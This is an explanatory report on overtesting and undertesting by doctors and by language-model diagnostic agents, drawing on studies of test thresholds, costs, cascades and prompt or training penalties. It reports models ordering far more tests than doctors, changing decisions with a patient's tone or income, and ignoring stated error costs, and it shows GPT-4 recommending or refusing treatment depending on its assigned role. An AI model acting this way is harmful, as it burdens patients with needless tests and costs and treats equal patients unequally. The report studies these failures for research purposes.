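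Financial incentives alone can't easily explain this pattern, because a doctor who gains from each test has no reason to skip the patients most likely to need one. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead point to errors of judgment. The doctors seemed to use too simple a model of risk and to give too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, especially chest pain. Moving tests from low-risk to high-risk patients could therefore save both money and lives, which makes it better than cutting tests across the board.

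### Thresholds and judgment in scans for lung clots

Doctors who test a lot may have a lower risk threshold for testing, or they may overestimate their patients' risk. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) separates a doctor's threshold for testing from errors in weighing particular risk factors. It uses data on 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients between 2000 and 2009. Doctors ordered a chest CT in 3.8% of the visits, and about 7% of the scans led to a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism.

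The tenth of doctors who scanned least ordered the test for 1.7% of their patients, and the tenth who scanned most ordered it for 8.2%. For each additional percentage point of patients that a doctor scanned, the share of scans that were positive was about a third of a percentage point lower. This suggests that the heavy users were scanning people at lower risk. If they had simply had sicker patients, a larger share of their scans should have been positive.

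In the model, each doctor orders a scan when their estimate of the chance of a positive result exceeds a personal threshold. Abaluck and colleagues estimate this threshold from marginal patients, the ones a doctor was only just willing to scan. If 5% of a doctor's marginal patients test positive, that doctor's threshold is about 5%. The average threshold was 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, so doctors differed widely. The emergency doctors received no fee for ordering a scan, and the researchers found no sign that limits on malpractice lawsuits affected the thresholds.

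The next step is to check the doctors' judgment of risk:

chance of a positive scan = threshold + error in weighing known risk factors + margin above the threshold

The margin is how far the doctor's estimate of the patient's risk exceeds the threshold. If doctors weigh the risk factors correctly, the error term is zero, and two groups of patients whom a doctor is equally inclined to scan should test positive equally often. The raw figures already suggest that the groups' rates of positive tests differ.

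| Patients | Share scanned | Positive scans | Share scanned among other patients | Positive scans among other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In hospital within the past 30 days | 4.7% | 19.8% | 3.8% | 6.6% |
| Earlier pulmonary embolism | 7.3% | 18.8% | 3.8% | 6.9% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Black patients | 3.1% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 6.8% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 4.7% | 5.2% | 3.6% | 7.4% |

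Patients who had recently been in the hospital were three times as likely as others to have a positive scan, but doctors scanned them only slightly more often. After adjusting for other risk factors, Abaluck and colleagues estimate that doctors underrated these patients' chance of a positive scan by about 11 percentage points. Doctors overrated the chance for patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease that, like a clot, causes breathlessness. They seem to have reacted strongly to symptoms and too little to medical history. The researchers can't tell whether doctors didn't know the history or knew it and underrated it. An agent that reads the whole record would help if doctors didn't know the history, and a better risk model would help if they underrated it.

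### When a scan counts as overtesting

To say how many doctors overtest, the researchers need a correct threshold to compare them with. They assume that treating a clot removes a 2.5% risk of death and value a life at $1 million, a low figure that reflects the patients' average age of about 77. Treatment is therefore worth $25,000. From this they subtract $1,700 for the harm that blood thinners can do and $2,800 for the cost of treatment, which leaves $20,500. If every positive scan were correct, a $300 scan would be worth ordering when the chance of a positive result was above

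$300 / $20,500 = 1.5%

But some positive scans are false alarms, which lead to patients getting blood thinners they don't need. If 4% of people without a clot test positive, the correct threshold rises to 6.2%. At that threshold, only about 2.8% of patients would have a clot, and more than six in ten positive scans would be wrong.

On this calculation, 84% of the doctors were overtesting, meaning their marginal scans cost more than they were worth. The share falls to 67% if the false-positive rate is 3%, and to 10% if there are no false positives. Abaluck and colleagues knew of only one study that had measured the false-positive rate, so the 84% figure depends on a single uncertain estimate.

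The threshold also depends on whose costs are counted. The researchers take society's perspective and use Medicare's payments as the cost. They also report how the threshold changes if the scan and the treatment are free, which is roughly the position of a patient with full insurance who cares only about her health. The last row of the table below applies their formula to a scan that costs $500, close to what private insurers paid.

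| Whose money counts | Cost of the scan | Cost of treatment | Lowest chance of a positive scan at which scanning pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's, only the patient's health | $0 | $0 | 4.3% |
| Medicare's | $300 | $2,800 | 6.2% |
| A private insurer's | $500 | $2,800 | 7.1% |

The average doctor's threshold of 5.6% lies between the first two rows, so that doctor scans too many people if Medicare's money counts and too few if only the patient's health counts. Abaluck and colleagues note that at a threshold of 4.3%, most of the overtesting disappears and a great deal of undertesting appears.

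### What better judgment would be worth

The researchers then simulate two improvements, both with a false-positive rate of 4%. In the first, every doctor whose threshold is too low raises it to 6.2% but misjudges risk as before. In the second, doctors keep their own thresholds but weigh the risk factors correctly.

| Scenario | Scans | Medical benefit | Net benefit after all costs |
|---|---|---|---|
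| What doctors did | 71,314 | $57.5 million | $13.5 million |
| No doctor's threshold is too low | 35,140 | $46.3 million | $21.4 million |
| Risk factors weighed correctly | 81,410 | $106.8 million | $49.1 million |
| The same, checked on separate data | 79,734 | $96.7 million | $41.6 million |

The higher thresholds eliminate half the scans and raise the net benefit by about 60%. They also lose $11 million of medical benefit, because a few of the patients who are no longer scanned do have a clot. Better judgment leads to more scans than before and more than triples the net benefit, mainly by finding clots that doctors had missed.

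Abaluck and colleagues conclude that misjudged risk costs more than four times as much as overtesting. To avoid mistaking noise for a pattern, they also estimated the weights on half the data and tried them on the other half, which gave a more cautious ratio of about three and a half. A tool could capture much of the benefit with a short list of factors, since five account for roughly 60% of the possible gain: a hospital stay in the past week, one in the past month, surgery in the past year, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and narrowed heart arteries.

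The simulation assumes that finding a clot is equally valuable in every patient. If it were less valuable in people with advanced cancer, for example, doctors might be right to scan them less often than their risk suggests. But doctors also scanned too few of the younger patients in the sample, who have more years of life to gain, so differences in value can't fully explain the undertesting.

### Laboratory tests and primary care

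Doctors also overtest and undertest when they order routine tests, not only in emergencies such as heart attacks and lung clots. *The Landscape of Inappropriate Laboratory Testing* (Zhi, Ding and colleagues, 2013) combined 42 studies that compared a total of 1.6 million laboratory test orders with explicit criteria. On average, 20.6% of the tests doctors ordered were unnecessary, and doctors failed to order 44.8% of the tests patients needed.

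The first percentage is a share of the tests ordered, and the second is a share of the tests needed. If both applied to the same clinic, then for every 100 tests ordered, about 21 would be unnecessary, and doctors would fail to order another 64 that patients needed. No clinic is known to have both rates, because the two averages come mostly from different studies of different tests. The estimate for missing tests is also much weaker. It rests on 18 measurements, compared with 114 for unnecessary tests.

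The measured rate of overtesting depends heavily on how a study defines an unnecessary test. Studies that counted a test as unnecessary unless there was a clear reason to order it found an average rate of 44.2%, while those that counted it as unnecessary only if there was a clear reason not to order it found 12.0%. An agent's developers face the same choice when they decide how to score an order that no guideline mentions.

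Zhi and colleagues also found that about 44% of tests at the start of an investigation were unnecessary, compared with 7% of repeat tests. The bigger problem therefore seems to be choosing the right test in the first place, which is a diagnostic agent's main job. Hospitals that want to cut waste often target repeat tests instead, such as checking a patient's blood salts for a fourth day when they have been normal.

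O'Sullivan, Albasri and colleagues (2018), in *Overtesting and undertesting in primary care*, reviewed 63 studies from 15 countries and found rates of inappropriate testing from 0.2% to 100%, a range too wide for an average to mean much. For echocardiography, an ultrasound scan of the heart, 54% to 89% of the patients who needed the scan did not get it, and 77% to 92% of the scans that doctors ordered were unnecessary. Both can be true if doctors send the wrong patients, and a clinic that did so could halve or double its heart scans and still miss most of the people who need one.

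Findings for other tests varied more widely. Doctors failed to order 38% to 78% of the breathing tests that patients needed, and 10% to 54% of upper endoscopies (examinations of the stomach with a camera) were unnecessary.

### What unneeded tests do to patients

An unneeded test can set off a cascade, in which one unclear result leads to more tests. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram for Cataract Surgery* (Ganguli and colleagues, 2019) examined cascades after an ECG, which is harmless and very cheap. Guidelines advise against a routine ECG before cataract surgery, but some Medicare patients get one anyway. The study compared the later heart care of patients with and without the ECG, and estimated that the cascades cost Medicare up to about ten times as much as the ECGs. An agent that counts only the price of the ECG would therefore miss most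 of its cost. The study can't rule out that doctors gave ECGs to patients they already suspected of having heart problems, which would exaggerate the cascade.

CT scans also expose patients to radiation. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging* (Smith-Bindman et al., 2025) estimates that the 93 million CT scans performed in the United States in 2023 will eventually cause about 103,000 cancers, or roughly one for every 900 scans. This is a projection from risk models based largely on survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan, and experts disagree about how well such models work at the low doses of a scan.

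The average also hides large differences between patients. Richardson, Solomon and colleagues (2018), in *A Computerized Method for Measuring Computed Tomography Pulmonary Angiography Yield*, put the lifetime cancer risk from one scan for a lung clot at up to 2.76%. Abaluck and colleagues, whose patients were mostly in their seventies, call the added risk minimal because cancers caused by radiation usually take many years to appear. An agent that gave every scan the same penalty for radiation would be too cautious about scanning older patients and not cautious enough about scanning younger ones.

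Estimates of the more immediate harms differ too. Richardson and colleagues give a 14% risk of kidney damage from the contrast dye. Abaluck and colleagues don't include kidney damage among the harms they describe, though they excluded patients with a history of kidney failure. They do count severe reactions to the dye, which occur in 0.02% of patients and kill about a tenth of those affected, or roughly one in 48,000 of all patients. They consider the most important medical risk to be a false positive, which leads to blood thinners and possible bleeding in someone who has no clot.

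### What missed diagnoses do to patients

Missed diagnoses seem to do more harm, though the estimates are less certain. *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker et al., 2023) estimates that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables about 795,000 Americans a year, of whom 371,000 die. It multiplies the number of new cases of dangerous diseases by rates of error and serious harm from earlier studies, so a mistake in any of those rates would also distort the total.

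An earlier report by Newman-Toker and others, written for a US government health research agency, covered only emergency departments. According to *Framing diagnostic error*, the report found that 5.7% of visits involve a diagnostic error, which affects about 7 million patients a year, and that 0.3% of patients suffer serious and preventable harm. Ten professional organizations in emergency medicine objected in a joint letter. According to *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report*, they questioned the studies the report cited, its interpretation of the data and its accuracy. The dispute is unsurprising, since annual estimates of diagnostic error in the United States range from 40,000 to 4 million cases.

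Studies that check individual records give smaller but more reliable numbers. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* reports diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 hospital inpatients (15%). The errors harmed 43 of those 52 patients, five severely.

The risk also depends on the disease. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* cites rates of missed diagnosis from 2.2% for heart attacks to 62.1% for spinal abscesses. A spinal abscess is an infection that often begins with back pain, and doctors usually confirm it with an MRI. The man with back pain in the first section has no fever or other warning sign, so the guidelines are right to advise him to wait. But an agent that learned to refuse all MRIs for back pain would miss the patients who most need one.

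Undertesting causes only some of this harm. Doctors also misread results, fail to follow them up, or never think of the disease. Zhi and colleagues cite a review of malpractice claims from outpatient care in which one in eight involved a failure to order a laboratory test or to interpret it correctly. In emergency departments, one in seven did. The shares don't cover scans, and patients who sue aren't typical, but the shares suggest that more testing would prevent only part of the harm.

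### Why a penalty on every test can backfire

If an agent has inherited doctors' errors of judgment, a fixed penalty for each dollar of testing can remove the wrong tests.

Suppose two patients, Anna and Ben, could get the invented test from the value-of-information section. Anna has chest symptoms that look alarming, and the agent estimates her risk at 6%, but her actual risk is 1%. Ben looks well, and the agent estimates his risk at 2%, but his actual risk is 5% because of a recent hospital stay. The test is worth nothing to Anna and $1,775 to Ben, but the agent estimates that it is worth $2,230 to Anna and $410 to Ben.

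| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's estimate of the risk | 6% | 2% |
| Real risk | 1% | 5% |
| Tested if the cost is $300 | Yes | Yes |
| Tested if the cost is $900 | Yes | No |
| Tested if the cost is $900 and the agent knows the real risk | No | Yes |

When the cost in the agent's formula rises from $300 to $900, the agent keeps the useless test and drops the valuable one. Its spending falls by half, so a benchmark that measures only cost would record an improvement. With correct risk estimates and the same $900 cost, the agent spends the same amount but tests the right patient.

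Across many patients, a penalty also removes some useless tests, because low estimates of risk are more often right than wrong. That is why the higher thresholds in the lung-clot simulation produced a net gain. But a uniform penalty can't add tests. If doctors or agents already overlook high-risk patients, it leaves those patients untested, along with others who would have been tested without it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer make the same criticism of health policies that treat waste purely as a problem of incentives.

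Better prediction can reduce both overtesting and undertesting, but correcting only part of a model can make the overall result worse. Abaluck and colleagues found that this sometimes happened when they fixed the weight on a single risk factor, because one error had been canceling out another. For example, a doctor who scans too readily but gives too little weight to cancer as a risk factor may scan cancer patients at about the right rate. A developer who improves one part of an agent's risk model therefore needs to check the effect on all its orders.

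### Can a model learn from past tests?

These risk models may overstate undertesting because they learn from tests that doctors chose to order. If doctors test only the sickest-looking patients among those with similar records, the model will predict high risk for the whole group. Doctors who were right to send the healthier-looking patients home will then be wrongly counted as undertesting.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained their model to predict what testing led to, not what doctors would order. If the few patients tested in a neglected group often turn out to be sick, such a model can predict high risk for the group even though doctors rarely test it.

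This doesn't solve the problem that doctors see things the record leaves out, but evidence other than test results bears on it. If doctors had good but unrecorded reasons for sending high-risk patients home, those patients should have done well over the next month, but many did not. Extra tests also should not have helped the high-risk patients who happened to arrive during high-testing shifts, but they did. Neither finding requires the model to have had test results for untested patients.

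Abaluck and colleagues have no such follow-up of untested patients and rely more on assumptions. They assume that information that doctors have but the records lack, such as a patient's appearance, follows the same pattern for all doctors and patients. Their results changed little when they allowed some doctors to have more of this information than others, or dropped their assumption about the shape of its distribution. These checks are reassuring about differences between doctors, but less so about differences between groups of patients. For instance, if doctors can more easily rule out a clot by looking at a patient who has just left the hospital, the model will overestimate how many such patients they should have scanned.

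The objection is strongest for patients whom doctors almost never test, because a model has few of their results to learn from and has to extrapolate from other people, who may be quite different. A randomized trial could settle the matter for these patients by offering the test to half of the high-risk patients whom doctors had planned to send home and comparing how the two halves fared.

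## What AI models order by default, and when told to save money

Current language models order far more tests than doctors do unless someone tells them to hold back. The most direct evidence is a study by Dvir Aran of the Technion in Israel, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford and their colleagues, published in *NEJM AI* in October 2026.

Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) tested 24 AI systems on notes from 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. Each system read the patient's presenting information and wrote its own plan. The researchers then priced every test and referral in that plan and in the treating doctor's written plan at 2026 Medicare rates. The plans from the 20 general-purpose models cost an average of $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the doctors' plans.

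### Tests for patients whose doctors ordered none

Tests accounted for $176 of the models' average cost per visit and $71 of the doctors', according to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026). Specialist referrals made up the rest, which works out to about $138 for the models and $26 for the doctors. The models also recommended nearly twice as many new drugs, but the totals don't include drug costs.

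The doctors ordered no tests in 133 of the 200 visits (66.5%), so their $71 average across all visits works out to an average of about $212 for the 67 visits where they did order tests. The models ordered tests in 45% to 79% of the 133 visits where the doctors ordered none, depending on the model.

The usual additions were a complete blood count, a metabolic panel (which checks blood salts, sugar, and the kidneys and liver), and tests for diabetes, thyroid disease and cholesterol. These tests are cheap, but they can easily raise a false alarm. A laboratory's normal range usually covers the middle 95% of healthy people, and a comprehensive metabolic panel has 14 measurements. If these varied independently, about half of healthy patients would have at least one abnormal result, but they don't, so the real share is lower. As with the ECGs before cataract surgery in the previous section, the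 follow-up can cost much more than the test.

TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed guidelines and included tests or other orders that the doctor had left out. The rest were not necessarily wasteful, because guidelines don't cover every situation. But a model that orders the same panel for most patients will sometimes be right by luck, and the patients who didn't need the panel still bear its costs.

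### Asking for cheaper plans

The researchers also tried prompts that told the models to save money. *AI Medical Suggestions Cost Triple Human Doctors* (Yeşil, 2026) reports the results as multiples of the doctors' cost, and the table below converts these multiples into approximate dollars.

| Who wrote the plan | Average cost per visit | Multiple of the doctors' cost |
|---|---|---|
| Treating doctors | $97 | 1 |
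| General-purpose models, default | $314 | 3.2 |
| Cheapest single system | $209 | 2.2 |
| Most expensive single system | $599 | 6.2 |
| Four systems built for medicine | $260 to $340 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Models with a "cost-aware" prompt | $240 | 2.5 |
| Models with a "parsimonious-but-safe" prompt | $135 | 1.4 |

The cost-aware prompt removed about a third of the excess, and the parsimonious one removed about four-fifths. The difference between the two prompts is more than $100 per visit, which exceeds the doctors' total spending per visit. A hospital that chooses one of them is also choosing how to weigh money against the benefits of testing, and under fee-for-service it has a financial reason to use neither.

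We can't tell from a lower bill which tests the models dropped, and they may be the valuable ones, as the example of Anna and Ben showed. The parsimonious prompt would clearly be an improvement if it mainly removed routine panels, but this would be much more doubtful if it also removed orders that guidelines supported.

The four systems with specialized medical training spent about as much on tests as the general-purpose ones, which suggests that more medical knowledge doesn't by itself teach a model when to stop ordering them.

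### How good a standard the doctors are

The $97 is what doctors spent, and the right amount may be higher. As the previous section showed, doctors fail to order many tests that patients need, so some of the gap may be undertesting by doctors. The study has no data on patient outcomes, so it can't show how much of the gap is undertesting by doctors and how much is overtesting by the models.

The notes came from MTSamples, a public collection of clinical notes. A model that reads a note can't look at the patient, ask another question or wait a day. A doctor who ordered nothing may have seen that the patient looked well, or may have had last month's blood results on another screen. This extra information would make the models look more wasteful than they would be if they had it too. But because the collection is public, some models may have read the doctors' plans during training, which would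 have made their own plans more like the doctors'.

Other language models extracted the orders from both sets of plans, and a suggestion to "consider" a test may have counted as an order. An agent that places its own orders would probably carry out more of these suggestions than a busy doctor, who might ignore half of them.

These are also Medicare prices. Medicare pays much less than private insurers for many tests, including the brain MRI in an earlier section, so the gap in dollars would be wider for a private insurer. The ratio of 3.2 could be higher or lower, depending on which tests and referrals account for the gap.

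Other comparisons with doctors had similar results. Pursuit's *The promise and peril of AI chatbots in healthcare* describes a test of three chatbots, ERNIE Bot, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They diagnosed more accurately than doctors but recommended unnecessary tests in more than 90% of cases, including CT scans for a patient wheezing from asthma. In *Evidence Is All You Need* (2024), two older models, Claude Sonnet-3.5 and Llama 3, chose scans about as accurately as clinicians but ordered significantly more scans per patient.

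### Yes-or-no decisions, and the same patient in different words

Asking a model for a plan may itself invite a long list. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking for three yes-or-no decisions: whether the patient can manage at home, whether they need to see a clinician, and whether they need a resource such as a test, scan or referral. Ten physicians made the same decisions. The correct answer for each original case was the majority view of three of them.

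The researchers measured two kinds of error separately. "Harm" covers failures to give patients care they need, and "overburden" covers unnecessary escalation. This way, they didn't have to decide how many unneeded scans are as bad as one missed illness. MIRA's score, described in the first section, includes such a judgment.

The doctors had low rates of both errors. Most of the five models had higher rates of overburden than the doctors, so the tendency to recommend too much isn't only a product of open-ended questions. But DeepSeek-R1-32B often had high rates of both errors on visits and resources, sending some people for care they didn't need and missing others who needed it. Raising the price of tests wouldn't help the people it missed.

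Gourabathina and colleagues then rewrote the cases in ways meant to leave the medical facts unchanged. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the description more emotional and colloquial, or added anxious hedging. GPT-4o got 91.7% of decisions right on the original cases, compared with 90.5% for the doctors, but its accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points on the emotional versions. Unnecessary escalation often became more common after the rewriting.

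An emotional description might contain real medical information, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority decision had stayed the same. The doctors' accuracy on decisions about tests and referrals rose by 1.4 points after the rewriting. GPT-4o's fell by 2.6 points, Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.6 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 19.5, while MedGemma-27B's barely changed.

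All five models are older, and newer ones may be more consistent. The standard also favors the doctors, since doctors' votes defined the right answers. But neither point explains why a model's decision about a scan would change with the patient's tone, which doesn't affect any party's costs or benefits.

A patient's income can also affect which tests a model recommends. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, varying the patient's background across 36 profiles while keeping the symptoms the same. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and often recommended no further tests for low-income patients.

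An agent that minimized each patient's own costs would produce much the same pattern. The models may have learned it from text about a health system that treats rich and poor patients differently. Because these models tend to order so many tests, the poorer patients may sometimes have received better medical advice. But two patients with the same symptoms shouldn't get different scans because of a line about income, unless somebody has decided that ability to pay should count.

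### A second opinion in two Nigerian clinics

Aran and colleagues conclude that the clinician who has seen the patient must decide what to order. This assumes that people can sort a model's good suggestions from its bad ones. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this with 660 patient visits at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. (Abaluck also led the study of scans for lung clots in the previous section.)

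A community health worker with a three-year diploma saw each patient and drafted a plan. A language model then commented on the draft, and the health worker could revise it. Neither plan affected the patient's care. A physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both plans without knowing which one the model had influenced. The research team also offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. This let the team check whether the tests in each plan would have found anything, and whether the plan had missed someone who was sick.

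The developers had written the model's prompt partly to avoid excessive laboratory testing. The health workers changed the tests in 33% of their plans, the diagnosis in 41% and the prescriptions in 54%, and they overwhelmingly found the feedback helpful. But they largely replaced malaria tests that would have been negative with tests for urinary infection and anemia that were also negative, and they didn't detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

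The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as toward it. The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. Their filtering reduced the amount of advice followed but did little to improve its quality. More experienced doctors might filter better, but the study didn't test that.

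Three academic physicians who later reviewed a sample of the notes preferred the plans written with the model's help, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The most likely reason is that the reviewers could judge only what was in the notes. Suppose a feverish child is unusually limp, but the health worker misses this and the physician notices it without recording it. If the model makes the plan for an ordinary fever more complete and consistent, a reviewer will see a better plan, but the physician who examined the child will see that it treats the wrong illness.

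The ratings by the clinic's own physicians also have a flaw. For the first few weeks, a software error meant that the physicians always read the unassisted plan first, so the researchers based those ratings on the 491 later visits. The laboratory results, which don't depend on anyone's opinion, agree with the clinic physicians' ratings.

The disagreement also matters for the study of 200 visits, which compared plans from written notes. A reviewer of those notes might find a model's long plan more thorough than the doctor's short one, even if the extra tests wouldn't help the patient. Training a model on such reviews would reward it for overtesting.

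*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an evaluation of 1,469 visits to primary care clinics in Kenya, is more favorable. It finds the model's suggestions largely well reasoned and suited to local conditions. In 62% of the visits, the suggestions had no visible effect on the clinician's decisions, and in 362 of those visits the clinician passed over advice that would have helped. In Nigeria, by contrast, human review let through a good deal of useless advice.

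### Stating the tradeoff in the prompt

A prompt such as "be parsimonious" leaves the exchange rate vague. The prompt could instead state exactly how bad each kind of error is. If missing a disease is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should raise the alarm when the probability of disease is above 1/21, or 4.8%, by the treatment-threshold formula from the value-of-information section. If a false alarm is 20 times as bad as a miss, the threshold should be 95.2%.

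In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave this way. They gave four models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. Each prompt stated the relative cost of the two possible errors, using one of 11 ratios from 20:1 to 1:20 and one of three wordings.

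A model that followed the instruction would answer "high" more readily as missed cases were given more weight, and less readily as false alarms were. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording showed both effects with the ratios in the right order. A larger number usually shifted the answers in the same direction whichever error it applied to, so the models seem to have responded more to the size of the number than to its meaning.

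The researchers also examined the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. They could use these numbers to estimate each woman's risk about as well as conventional statistical methods can, and to tell which error the prompt had described as worse. The models therefore had both pieces of information but didn't reliably combine them to make the right decision.

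The models also had a default tradeoff between missed cases and false alarms. With no instruction about costs, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 88% of the women who would develop diabetes and 51% of those who would not. A clinic that installed the model would get this balance even though nobody chose it.

These models were small or older and answered in a single word, and their task was to classify risk, not to order tests. Models that reason at length before answering may do better. The parsimonious prompt in the *NEJM AI* study removed most of the excess cost, so models can follow an instruction to do less. That doesn't show they can follow an instruction to value a QALY at $100,000. A hospital would need to test this by changing the number and checking that the orders change correctly.

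A concrete limit may be easier for a model to follow than a ratio. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to act as doctors deciding which preventive services to discuss with two patients, in either a 40-minute visit or a short visit with five minutes for prevention. In the short visit, the median number of services that the models and a group of real doctors planned to discuss fell from 11.5 to 4 for one patient and from 9 to 4 for the other. The services they kept usually offered more years of life each than the ones they dropped. Like the budgets described earlier, such time limits contain a hidden exchange rate.

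### Putting a price on tests during training

Training can change a model's test ordering more firmly than a prompt can. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a diagnostic agent that loses reward for each test it orders. The penalty for most tests was between 0 and 1. In one experiment, the researchers raised it to 10 for a complete blood count, one of the tests that models add most often.

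After training with the new penalty, the agent ordered the blood count in 2.5% of cases instead of 19.2%. Its diagnoses became somewhat worse. The F1 score, which reflects both missed and false diagnoses on a scale of 100, fell from 84.1 to 81.9 when every case counted equally and from 81.3 to 77.8 when every disease counted equally. The larger fall when diseases counted equally suggests that diagnoses worsened most for patients with the less common diseases.

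An explicit objective can therefore be very effective at reducing orders for a particular test. The experiment used an extreme price to see whether the agent would respond, so it is weak evidence of what a sensible price would do. It does show that the blood counts the agent gave up had been helping its diagnoses somewhat.

Training that rewards better diagnosis can raise the cost of testing. *MedAction* compares a model before and after such training on 100 hard cases, with tests at Medicare prices. The trained model's average bill rose from $841 to $1,011 because it investigated for longer, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 70%. That is about $700 per extra correct diagnosis, compared with $85,000 when moving from the budgeted version of Microsoft's panel to the most expensive one. The extra tests were probably worth the money for patients with a treatable disease, so a higher bill alone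 isn't evidence of overtesting.

### Why the models order so much

Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that developers train models to be broadly helpful and harmless, and evaluate medical models on factual questions, without asking them to weigh clinical tradeoffs. People who rate written answers may well prefer the one that mentions every possible test. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that academic reviewers in Nigeria preferred the assisted plans, but none of these studies tests it directly. To do so, researchers would need to train the same model twice, once with ratings that reward thoroughness and once with ratings that penalize unneeded tests, and compare which tests each version orders.

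Another possible explanation for overtesting is that the model bears none of a test's cost. The Kenyan system cost about half a cent per visit to run, and it would have cost no more if the clinicians had ordered every scan it could suggest. This explanation has the most experimental support, because models order fewer tests when a prompt attaches a cost to tests or training penalizes them. But the support is indirect, since a penalty can reduce overtesting whatever its cause.

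Aran warns of "defensive medicine at scale", and the study finds that the models' ordering resembles defensive medicine. A model can't be sued, but it may have learned the habit from the writing of people who can. There is good evidence that models imitate doctors in other ways. Avnat and colleagues found that the models' ranking of preventive services closely matched the doctors', with a correlation of 0.83, and that the models neglected diet and exercise even more than the doctors did. (The prompts did tell them to play doctors, which makes the match less surprising.)

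Copying what doctors order can't explain the main result, though, because the models added tests to visits in which doctors had ordered none. If imitation is the cause, the models are more likely copying what doctors write in textbooks, exam answers and published cases, where there is little reason to describe a patient who needs no tests. No study here separates the effect of this copying from the effect of the ratings.

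The last possibility is that the models order tests to make up for information they lack. Abaluck and colleagues partly tested this by giving their model the symptoms the physician had recorded instead of the health worker's less complete account. The model's advice improved, but closed only a small fraction of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'.

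## Who sets the objective in practice

In the *NEJM AI* study, changing the prompt cut the models' average bill from $314 to $135 per visit, so whoever writes an agent's prompt has a large influence on how many tests patients get. Others also influence testing. The developer trains the model, somebody chooses the prices and the exchange rate, and the hospital adjusts the settings. A sponsor may pay for influence, and the insurer decides whether to pay for what the agent orders.

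The best-documented cases of such influence concern prescriptions, rehabilitation, procedures and billing. They show where the controls are and who has used them, but most claims about how much the same controls affect test ordering are still predictions.

### The developer's training

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) explains that value judgments enter a language model before any hospital buys it. The developer selects and filters the training text. Paid contractors then write example answers, and raters rank the model's answers so that further training favors the ones they prefer. A small group can have a large effect. About 40 contractors recruited through crowdsourcing websites did this work for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

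These rankings may be one reason models order so many tests, as the previous section suggested. Doctors and patients can't see any of this. Yu and colleagues point out that GPT-4's exact training details aren't public and that nobody can trace how a particular question leads to a particular answer.

They also describe a much simpler tool whose designers' choices affected care. The eGFR equation estimates how well the kidneys filter blood from the result of a creatinine blood test, and doctors use the estimate to help decide who can get a kidney transplant. The designers aimed for accuracy, and until 2021 guidelines recommended adjusting the result if the patient was Black because this had made the equation more accurate. In 2020 major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment, partly because it could delay Black patients' access to a transplant, and a national task force then recommended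 an equation without it.

Critics could challenge the adjustment because the equation is short and published, so anyone could work out how it changed a patient's result. A language model that tends to add scans has no line a critic can point to, so someone has to run it on many cases and count the orders.

### The prices and the exchange rate

The developers of the research agents chose the prices and the trade-off, and most of these are in the published papers. Less is public about commercial products. Pfeffer and colleagues cite an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into an AI-backed algorithm that users could adjust to produce more denials of care. The promised saving was $3 for every $1 spent on the algorithm.

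Adjusting such an algorithm toward denial has much the same effect as raising λ in an agent's formula, because care must then meet a stricter standard before anyone pays for it. A doctor would see the denial but not the setting, so couldn't tell whether a request had failed on medical grounds or because someone had tightened the standard. The promised return is also purely financial, so a denied scan adds to the saving whether or not the patient needed it.

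### The system prompt

A system prompt is a standing instruction that a company or hospital gives a model before the user types anything. Users usually can't see it.

Yu and colleagues use the case of a 14-year-old boy to show what such an instruction can do. His height has always been at the tenth percentile for his age. His growth hormone level in a standard test is 8, which is low by the American cutoff of 10 but normal by the cutoff of 7 used in many other countries. Treatment would mean about two years of daily injections, with rare side effects, and he would gain perhaps two centimeters of height or none. The researchers gave GPT-4 this case once in the role of the treating physician, once as the insurance company and once as the boy's parents.

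Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports the outcome as described by Isaac Kohane, one of the paper's coauthors. The model recommended the hormone in the role of a pediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientific argument for refusing it in the role of an insurance representative.

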